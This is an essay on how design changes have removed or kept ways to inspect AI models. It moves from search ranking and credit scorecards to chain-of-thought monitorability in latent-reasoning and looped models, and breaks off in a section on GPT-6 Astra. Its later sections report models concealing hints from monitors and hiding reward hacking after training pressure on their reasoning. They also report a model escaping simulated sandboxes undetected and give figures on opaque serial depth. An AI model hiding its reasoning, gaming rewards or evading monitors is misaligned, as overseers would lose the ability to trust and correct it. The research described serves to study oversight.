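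Google began adding learned ranking with RankBrain in 2015. The next year Amit Singhal, the head of search, left after 15 years, and the company's head of machine learning replaced him. This led MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* to ask whether people would stop shaping search results. They did not stop at once, and in 2017 Google's Gary Illyes said that machine learning would not take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2017). Two years later his colleague John Mueller said that many people who worked on search quality could debug almost any query (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2019).

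Google also limited where it used learned systems. Nayak testified, according to Search Engine Land, that signals first reduce tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, and that machine learning enters in the next phase. Debugging is probably not the only reason for this order, since running a large network on every candidate page would be slow. Google's engineers also found that they could break down the output of DeepRank, a later system that uses a language model, into signals resembling the traditional ones. This partly restored a way to inspect the system, and combining the two kinds of signals gave better results than before.

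Google's lawyers were on both calls, and the company was arguing that rivals could copy its work if it had to share its data, so it had a reason to stress how much skilled human effort went into the signals. But Illyes gave the same explanation three years before the government sued, and the account of the hand-tuned formula is even older.

Google's restraint may not last. Nayak said in 2025 that the company was rethinking search from the ground up and giving language models a more prominent role.

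### Lenders that must give reasons

American lenders have less freedom to choose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to be specific, so telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A post titled *Reg B adverse action* quotes the relevant passage.

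A traditional scorecard makes this easy. Suppose an applicant needs 130 points and gets 105:

| Item | Points received | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 75 | 55 |
| Years at current address | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The lender can name the items with the largest shortfalls, which here are credit use and length of residence.

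A learned model may combine items in ways that are harder to separate. For example, it might deduct 30 points only when an applicant has both high credit use and a short time at the current address. Correcting either problem would restore all 30 points, so the two corrections add up to 60, twice the actual deduction. SHAP, the method for estimating which inputs mattered, would assign 15 points to each problem when comparing this applicant with one who had neither. That split is a sensible convention, but the lender has to choose it, whereas the scorecard's shortfalls come directly from the calculation.

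The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, issued guidance on such models in 2022. According to the National Law Review's summary, a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated, too opaque or too new. The CFPB (2023) added that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons are inaccurate or too vague. The bureau withdrew the 2022 guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed an interpretation of the law, but the regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

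That duty protects only a small part of what a scorecard offers. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why an item counted against someone. The copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Colorado will require more from January 2027. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Checking this data still won't show customers how the model weighed it.

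It's less clear that the law has kept opaque models out of lending. A lender can use one if it can give accurate reasons for its decisions afterwards. The bureau probably wouldn't have issued two rounds of guidance on complex models if no lender had been using or considering them. Scorecards may also have survived on merit, since Hoadley's scorecard at Fair, Isaac slightly outperformed a neural network. The legal duty is good evidence that a way to inspect models can become compulsory, but weaker evidence that such a requirement has slowed a change of design.

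### What made people hold on

Google and the lenders both had employees who needed a way to inspect their models in their ordinary work. Google's engineers used the debugging window to investigate bad results, and lenders need reasons every time they refuse an applicant. Both also faced consequences when inspection failed. Google faced public criticism when a Holocaust denial site ranked first for a question about whether the Holocaust occurred, and a lender that gives false reasons risks enforcement action.

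Chess players read Stockfish's table of scores, but the developers decided whether to keep it, and their tests measured playing strength. Similarly, the researchers who wanted attention maps were not the engineers trying to make transformers run faster.

But a way to inspect a model can be lost even when the people who use it every day also decide whether to keep it. Translation engineers could look up and edit phrase tables, and Tesla's engineers said that separate modules were much easier to debug. Both gave up these advantages because they expected the new design to work better. Google's formula roughly matched its best learned model in 2008, and Hoadley's scorecard beat the network, so keeping the inspectable version sacrificed little or no performance. The Rashomon argument would predict this for problems with a manageable number of named inputs and noisy outcomes. With only two such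 cases, both included because the way to inspect the model survived, nobody can separate the effect of having a daily user from the effect of having little performance to lose.

The legal duty to give reasons applies only to lenders, and it matters most if black-box models become much more accurate than inspectable ones. If a language model ranks pages much better than the named signals do, Google can decide to give up the debugging those signals allow, but a lender in the same position would still have to give every rejected applicant a specific reason.

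## Counting the cases: the base rate and how far to trust it

Nine of the thirteen changes removed a way to inspect a model or left only a weaker one. Only one of those nine was made mainly to save computation, memory or time. The coding in the table below is original to this history, and no second person has coded the cases independently.

| Change | Class | Effect on the handle | Noticed within two years | Recovered |
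|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees to random forests | Broad only | Lost | Yes | Partly |
| Named text features to embeddings | Broad only | Lost | Yes | Partly |
| Image descriptors to learned features | Broad only | Weakened | No | Partly |
| Phrase tables to neural translation | Broad only | Lost | No (late) | Partly |
| Staged to end-to-end speech recognition | Broad only | Lost | No | Partly |
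| Driving modules to one network | Broad only | Lost | Yes | Partly |
| Written robot plans to direct action | Broad only | Lost | Yes | Partly |
| Named chess terms to a neural evaluation | Broad only | Lost | No | Partly |
| ReLU to smooth and gated activations | Broad only | Unchanged | – | – |
| Recurrent networks to self-attention | Strict | Gained | Yes | – |
| Stored attention maps to fused kernels | Strict | Moved elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
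| Dense layers to mixtures of experts | Strict | Gained | Yes | – |
| Attention to state-space and linear-attention layers | Strict | Weakened | Yes | Partly |

### Four shares

The strict class contains four changes, and the broad class contains those four plus the other nine. The bottom two rows of the next table cover whether people noticed or recovered a loss, so they count only the changes that removed a way to inspect models.

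| Share | Strict class | Broad class | 95% interval, broad class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle lost or weakened | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 42% to 87% |
| Handle gained | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 4% to 42% |
| Loss unnoticed at the time | 0 of 1 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 19% to 73% |
| Loss later recovered in part | 1 of 1 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 70% to 100% |

Under the theory, losses should outnumber gains, especially among changes made for efficiency. Losses did outnumber gains across all thirteen changes, by nine to two. But the four efficiency changes produced two gains and one loss, while eight of the nine changes made for accuracy or to save labour produced a loss. If the nine losses had fallen at random among the thirteen changes, the efficiency changes would have had at most one loss about 5% of the time. The difference could therefore be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that saving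 computation makes models opaque.

The theory's predictions about recovery were more accurate. As it predicted, people can fully recover only the handle that a program had merely stopped storing, the attention maps that fused kernels discard. The 100% in the last row is based on a lenient standard, which counts a handle as recovered if one published method restores some of the information. None of the nine lost or weakened handles has been fully recovered.

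### The interval around 69%

Thirteen cases could easily produce nine losses even if the underlying rate were well above or below 69%. The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable for small samples. With 13 cases and a true share of one half, it contains the truth only 90.8% of the time instead of 95%, according to Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval is

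(X + κ²/2) / (n + κ²) ± κ√n / (n + κ²) · √(p(1 − p) + κ²/4n)

where X is the number of losses, n the number of cases, p the share X/n, and κ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here X is 9, n is 13, p is 0.692 and κ² is 3.84.

Centre: (9 + 1.92) / (13 + 3.84) = 0.648

Half-width: 7.07 / 16.84 × √(0.213 + 0.074) = 0.420 × 0.536 = 0.225

The interval therefore runs from 42% to 87%, a width of 45 percentage points. Its centre is below 69% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that starts from a deliberately uninformative assumption about the rate, is almost the same, at 42% to 89% in Brown and colleagues' table.

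For the strict class, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 70%, which is consistent with the view that efficiency changes rarely remove a way to inspect models and with the view that they usually do. Halving the width of the interval for the broad class would take about 60 cases.

### Recoding the doubtful cases

The intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the coding, and several of the codes are debatable. Reversing those codes would change the share of lost or weakened handles as follows.

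| Recoding | Strict class | Broad class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Fused kernels to "weakened", because maps of long texts take so much memory | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Mixtures of experts to "weakened", because gradient estimates became less reliable | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Smooth activations to "weakened", because inactive neurons are no longer exactly zero | 1 of 4 (25%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
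| All three of these | 3 of 4 (75%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| Learned image features and state-space layers to "moved elsewhere" | 0 of 4 (0%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Embeddings placed in the strict class | 2 of 5 (40%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Batch normalization added to the strict class as "weakened" | 2 of 5 (40%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The broad share stays above half throughout. The strict share ranges from none to three quarters, and changing only the codes for fused kernels and mixtures of experts is enough to vary it from one quarter to three quarters. Placing embeddings in the strict class also weakens the contrast between efficiency and accuracy, since a split that uneven would then arise by chance about 12% of the time.

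The share of unnoticed losses is just as sensitive. It falls to 3 of 9 if Koehn and Knowles' warning about neural translation counts as timely, and rises to 5 of 9 if a warning about embeddings counts only when it is about word2vec itself.

### Which changes reached the list

The list probably contains too many losses, because they are easier to remember than changes that left inspection unaffected. It leaves out, for example, two widely adopted ways of saving memory. Engineers halved the memory that a model's weights take up by storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and they reduced memory use during text generation by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. People can still read the attention maps and activations as before. Adding these two changes as "unchanged" would lower the strict share to 1 of 6 and the broad share to 9 of 15, or 60%. A more thorough search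 would surely find more unchanged cases.

However, the share may be lower than the risk in a new proposal, because engineers may have held back the designs that were hardest to inspect.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, did a comparable exercise for technology in general. To learn how likely AI is to improve in a sudden jump, it looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

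The group measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a quantity grows by two units a year, then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump counts as 95 years. Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of more than ten years. Twelve (32%) had a jump of more than 100 years that also broke clearly with the earlier trend.

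AI Impacts' cases were no more randomly selected than the list of thirteen. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group collected about ninety suggestions, many from readers, friends and a public bounty, and followed no formal procedure for choosing among them. The group was deliberately looking for jumps and dropped many suggestions for lack of data, so it offers its percentages only as a loose upper bound. The 69% figure for adopted changes is best read similarly, as more likely too high than too low.

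In other respects AI Impacts' rules were better. A jump had to pass a numerical threshold, whereas "weakened" has none. The group published a list of the suggestions it had not used, so readers can check for omissions. It also traced its 88 jumps to 63 separate events, which keeps one invention from being counted several times. Famous cases could also fail the test. Penicillin produced no jump of more than ten years in US syphilis deaths, and AlexNet produced none in image-recognition errors, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

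But numerical thresholds didn't remove the need for judgement. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps if the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential, and none if it is treated as hyperbolic.

A better count would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a record of every design change between successive releases of one model family. Two people would then classify each change without seeing each other's answers.

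### Cases that share a cause

The Wilson formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not. In seven of the thirteen (embeddings, image features, translation, speech, driving, robots and chess), researchers replaced separate or named parts with a learned neural network. Once neural networks had worked well in some of these fields, people in the others had good reason to try them. All seven changes removed or weakened a way to inspect the model, but they may amount to one case rather than seven.

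Researchers who compare societies call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* recounts his point that customs societies inherited from a common source are copies of one original, so they cannot count as independent results of the same cause.

The error can be large. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which neighbours resembled each other but the two variables of interest were unrelated. When the resemblance was strong, a standard analysis gave false positives in up to 77% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. The researchers also reanalysed twelve published correlations and found half compatible with no association.

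For the thirteen changes, a rough correction is available from trials that assign whole classes of students, instead of individuals, to a teaching method. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the number of students such a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the size of a group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). When groups differ in size, the cautious choice is to set m to the size of the largest, which contains seven of the thirteen changes. In practice, most values of ρ are between 0 and 0.2. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2, so the thirteen cases carry about as much information as 13/2.2 = 5.9 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 32% and 92%. If ρ is 0.5, they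 are equivalent to 3.25 independent cases, and the interval runs from 23% to 94%.

The higher value may be closer to the truth, because outcomes within the groups are very similar. All seven changes that introduced a neural network removed a way to inspect the model. Of the five that altered an existing neural design (self-attention, fused kernels, mixtures of experts, state-space layers and activations), only one did. Random forests belong to neither group. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that when the members of each group are identical, measuring more than one per group adds nothing. In that extreme case, the record contains only three observations, one from each group and one from random forests.

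### The reference class problem

Suppose a company merges a voice assistant's speech recogniser and language model into one network to save memory. Past cases support several estimates of how likely its engineers are to lose a way to inspect the system.

| Reference class | Handle lost or weakened |
|---|---|
| All thirteen changes | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Changes made mainly to save computation, memory or time | 1 of 4 (25%) |
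| Changes made for accuracy or to save labour | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Neural network in place of separate or named parts | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Alteration to an existing neural design | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The merger belongs to the class with a 25% share if we classify it by the company's motive, and to the class with a 100% share if we classify it by what it does to the system. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem, usually raised against defining probability as a frequency, also affects versions of the main rival definitions, so abandoning frequencies does not easily solve it.

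*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* makes the more hopeful argument that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as a lender, though the tools still can't settle the probability for one individual. Someone forecasting a single architecture change from thirteen cases is in a worse position than the lender.

Whether a change removes a handle probably depends more on what it does to the readable parts than on why anyone made it. In the braking example, the distance would disappear whether engineers merged the two stages for speed or for accuracy. If so, the voice assistant's engineers should expect to lose the transcript that used to pass between the two stages. But the 7 of 7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever drew the line between that class and the others already knew how all thirteen cases had turned out,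 and a line drawn that way tends to separate the cases neatly.

### What the count supports

People who worry about opaque AI often treat three different claims as one: that new designs often remove ways to inspect models, that nobody notices when this happens, and that models as a whole are becoming harder to inspect.

The count supports the claim that adopted changes have often removed or weakened a way to inspect models. The share that did so is above half under every recoding of the cases, and even the interval that allows for some dependence between cases starts at 32%. The count does not support the narrower claim that changes made for efficiency often do so, because there are only four such cases, and one loss in four is compatible with almost any rate.

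The evidence that ways to inspect models disappear unnoticed is mixed. In five of the nine losses, someone described the problem in print within two years. But a loss counts as noticed here if even one paper described it, and most users may never have read that paper. The designers themselves acknowledged a loss in only two of the nine cases.

The count cannot show whether models as a whole have become harder to inspect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) takes a strong view that they have, stating that over three decades AI moved from interpretable, efficient algorithms based on expert knowledge to models that perform far better but are "neither efficient nor interpretable". The paper attributes this to the dense connections in neural networks, which let many features interact in ways that are hard to separate. The trade-off it describes fits the eight losses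 that came with gains in accuracy or savings in labour.

But the count can't establish a trend in total inspectability, because it weights every case equally. The loss of a phrase table that engineers used every day counts as much as the loss of a plan that only a few roboticists read. The count also covers only what happened to a way of inspecting models when one design replaced another, so it misses tools that arrived separately. Sparse autoencoders, for example, let researchers find readable features in models that weren't designed to have them. Chains of thought are missing too, because they did not come from any of the thirteen changes.

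## Experiments on reasoning formats: written chains, hidden states and looped layers

None of the thirteen changes replaced the readable chain of thought. Writing out a chain is slow because the model runs once for every token and may need thousands of tokens for one question. Researchers have therefore built models that reason in hidden states or run each token through the same layers several times. They have also begun to test how much people can still learn by inspecting such models.

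### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose a model has to follow 1,000 instructions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A transformer with 60 layers can run only 60 layers in sequence before it writes a token. Attention does not remove this limit, because a layer processing a new token can use only what the same layer had available for earlier tokens. Results from the top of the network can therefore get back to the bottom only through the token that the model writes, which becomes part of its next input.

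Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to think out loud on tasks that are hard enough. This forces the model to put information into the text, but not to state it plainly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* acknowledges that a transformer could in theory hide a calculation undetectably in innocent-looking text.

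So far, models seem to be bad at evading a monitor, a second program that reads their reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The same paper cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to avoid alerting a monitor during tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought.

A model's written reasoning is readable mainly because models learn to write by imitating people. Later training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not people can follow it, so the written reasoning could become harder to read as developers do more of this training.

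### Opaque serial depth in numbers

The formal definition of opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable points, treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, for example, because a circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair. In full, the definition is

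opaque serial depth = max over u of [ min over C of (longest path through C) ]

where u is any readable output and C is any circuit that calculates u from the readable points before it. C also has to be of reasonable size, because a gigantic table of answers to every possible input could make a long calculation look short. Nobody can check every possible circuit, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Making a standard transformer much larger therefore adds fairly little depth.

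Redwood Research, the AI safety group that produced *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gives a rough formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 · log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is the number of activations for each token, length is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. If the width is 8,192 and the length is 131,072, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. The table applies this to a model with 60 layers that takes 1,000 reasoning steps.

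| Design | Layers in a row without readable text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass for each written token | 60 | 5,160 |
| Four loops for each written token | 240 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 hidden steps, then an answer | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

The first design also runs 60,000 layers in total, but it writes a token after every 60. Redwood found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000. (Redwood counts operations slightly differently from Google DeepMind, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for Gemma.)

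Looping doesn't always add depth. If engineers replace a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice, the depth stays the same and the new model has half as many layers of weights to store. Written reasoning becomes less necessary only if they use looping to make the model deeper.

A second way to save memory could add far more depth. A model with four loops normally stores separate keys and values for each loop. Engineers can cut this storage by three quarters by keeping only those from the last loop. The first loop on the next token then reads keys and values from the previous token's last loop. Each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer made, so every token can add three loops, or 180 layers, to the longest chain of sequential calculation. After 1,000 tokens, that chain could reach about 180,000 layers and bypass all the written tokens. Whether a model would learn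 to use this route depends on its training.

Measuring opaque serial depth also requires deciding which points are readable. Redwood counts a point as readable if the model produces ordinary tokens there, whose meanings it first learned from human material, and if training does not backpropagate through those tokens as it would through activations. A company can apply this rule before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. But the rule counts text as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish. Opaque serial depth therefore measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, rather than how much occurs in a particular model.

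The depth estimate also depends on the assumed number of steps. The figure of 28.6 for DiffusionGemma assumes 48 passes over each block of text. Engels and colleagues note that the model normally uses 12 to 16, which makes its usual depth about a third as large.

Two of the thirteen changes, mixture of experts and linear attention, may also have altered depth. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture had only 28 layers and a much shorter input, so the experts may not be the reason for the lower figure. Linear attention can increase depth. Redwood found unusually high depth per layer in Kimi-K3, which uses a form of linear attention, and considers this somewhat concerning.

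### Replacing written steps with hidden ones

Coconut, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final activations straight back into the network instead of writing a token between reasoning steps. Training begins with written solutions and replaces one written step at a time with a hidden one, until no written steps remain. CODI, introduced in 2025, trains a model on written and hidden reasoning side by side, pushing the activations from hidden reasoning to match those from written reasoning at a key token.

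Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared both methods with written reasoning in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a Llama model (about 1 billion). The hidden methods used six hidden steps per question. The table shows the results on arithmetic word problems.

| Reasoning | GPT-2: correct | GPT-2: tokens | Llama: correct | Llama: tokens |
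|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

Hidden reasoning used less than half as many tokens as written reasoning. CODI matched written reasoning in the small model but did slightly worse in the larger one. Coconut did much worse, although an earlier team had reached 45.3% with it on the same Llama model.

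Hidden reasoning seemed to do better on logic puzzles. With GPT-2, Coconut solved 98.0% of one set, compared with 74.2% for written reasoning. Coconut's designers had suggested that its hidden states explored many possible paths at once. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut out all the hidden steps, the models nearly always gave the same answer.

They then trained single models that could answer directly, reason in writing or reason in hidden states, so that all three methods had the same training. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's hidden steps no longer had any advantage over answering directly. On arithmetic, written reasoning beat hidden reasoning by 3.5 and 19.2 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, and by 19.9 and 29.3 in the Llama models.

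Hidden reasoning therefore lagged further behind written reasoning in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards. Hidden reasoning could also save more than these tests suggest, because the written solutions were only about 30 tokens long. Still, these results give developers little reason to switch unless, like the robot engineers described earlier, they cannot wait for a model to write out its reasoning.

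### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, still writes its reasoning as text but does more work before each token. The number of layers that each token passes through is

fixed layers + loops × looped layers

A model with four fixed layers and four looped layers that run 32 times, for example, passes each token through 4 + 32 × 4 = 132 layers but stores weights for only eight. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only its middle layers. ByteDance's Ouro models repeat all their layers. The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which it normally runs four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. Looping saves memory but not computation, because the model still has to compute all 192 layers for every token.

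A model's text may reveal less if the model can do more computation before writing. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this by adding hints to questions. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed reliance on the hint.

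A model might have answered correctly anyway, so their score allows for this:

score = (share of correct answers in which the monitor spots the hint) / (minimum share of correct answers due to the hint)

Suppose the model gets 50% of questions right without hints and 80% with them. At least 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%, are then due to the hint. If the monitor detects the hint in 30% of correct answers, the score is 0.30/0.375 = 0.8. Scores above 1 count as 1.

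The researchers also told the models to conceal the hint. Under that instruction, the smaller Ouro model's scores fell on three tasks when it ran eight loops instead of the usual four:

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. The model's accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so worse performance probably does not explain the drop. Running the model for twice the usual number of loops might explain it. The logic test also had only 50 questions.

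Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although these comparisons are less reliable because the models also differed in their training. Wang and colleagues left Huginn out of their main tests because it reasoned poorly, rarely used the hints and did not reliably follow the instruction to conceal them. The experiments therefore show that extra loops can make text less revealing in some small models, but not that looping always does so or how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

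### Whether people can read hidden steps

Hidden steps would limit inspection less if people could translate them back into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this by taking each hidden step, applying the conversion that a model normally uses to choose its next token, and listing the ten most likely tokens.

In one question, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the problem is to find her total time for three crosswords and eight sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In one Coconut model, the most likely token was "30" at an early hidden step, "40" at a later one and "70" at the last, so the model appeared to be following the same steps as the written solution.

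To check this on many questions, the researchers started from the final answer and searched backwards for the numbers needed to produce it. They found a complete standard solution for between 65% and 93% of the arithmetic questions the models answered correctly. But the method requires already knowing the solution, and with ten tokens at every step, some of the right numbers could appear by chance.

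A second method partly avoids both problems. It proposes a calculation that might explain a hidden step, then changes the question to see whether the step changes as expected. For example, if Carmen solved four crosswords instead of three, "30" should become "40". The method found a verified solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. People would therefore struggle to read hidden reasoning when the answer was wrong, which is when they would most want to read it, although the failure to find a solution could itself be a reason to distrust the answer.

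Readable numbers may also appear in hidden steps that do not affect the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) addresses this by comparing Coconut with a version that uses the same format and training stages but does not feed its hidden states back. If a pattern appears in both, it can't be evidence that Coconut reasons through that feedback.

These results fit the code "weakened" better than "lost", at least for short arithmetic problems. Those may be the easiest case, because they took at most eight steps and the models had learned from solutions in which every step was readable. The results give no reason to expect the method to work as well on a model that had developed its own way to plan for thousands of steps.

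### When a model no longer needs to write

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative without using hidden states or looped layers. If a model becomes able to solve a problem in one forward pass, the written reasoning is no longer necessary, even if the model still produces some.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems that earlier models solved would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, covered in the next section, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

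OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of such changes. It found that models reasoned better without text when they had lower perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without text.

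draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues from a wider collection of evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently increase this ability. The post asks all leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing, as OpenAI has done.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect written reasoning by avoiding certain architectures, because nearly every developer tries to improve prediction, and better prediction makes the text less necessary. Measuring opaque serial depth would not reveal the change, because two models with the same layers have the same depth even if one has learned to use those layers much better.

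OpenAI's researchers also measured how well models could control their chains of thought, for example by leaving out something they had been told not to mention. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase this control, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI's results from earlier in 2026 were more reassuring. Control increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The two findings are not strictly contradictory, since the later one is only that some kinds of post-training can increase control, but developers can no longer assume that post-training will keep it low.

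Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write out an honest solution, and a model that can leave something out of its chain of thought may do so only when asked. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens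 of thousands of words.

Monitoring a model's actions is useful, but it can't fully replace readable reasoning. The institute told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

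Information about monitoring may also change how models write. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it.

### Training on the text itself

Developers can make a chain of thought less reliable by trying to improve it. If they penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

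Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which this kind of pressure had affected the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

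Hidden cheating increased more than these percentages show. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it admitted fell from about 89 to about 80, so a reader who counted only admissions would have concluded that the training was working.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. The architecture did not change in Google's example, and the model's opaque serial depth would have been the same before and after.

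Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to include in its reasoning as much information as possible about its eventual output. The researchers first made models harder to monitor, either by shortening their reasoning or by training them against a monitor. The method then restored much of the lost monitorability. It also made unaltered models' behaviour easier to predict on three sets of safety tests. But the method changes what a model writes, so it could not be applied in the same way to a model that reasons only in hidden states.

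## A deployed case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days earlier, journalists had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which means it ran tokens through some of its layers more than once. Researchers still disagree about whether this design contributed to the drop in monitorability.

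### The leak and the reply

The story broke on Tuesday 1 September in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It credited the technique with improving Astra's performance, but warned that such models would reveal less of their "thinking". The source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.)

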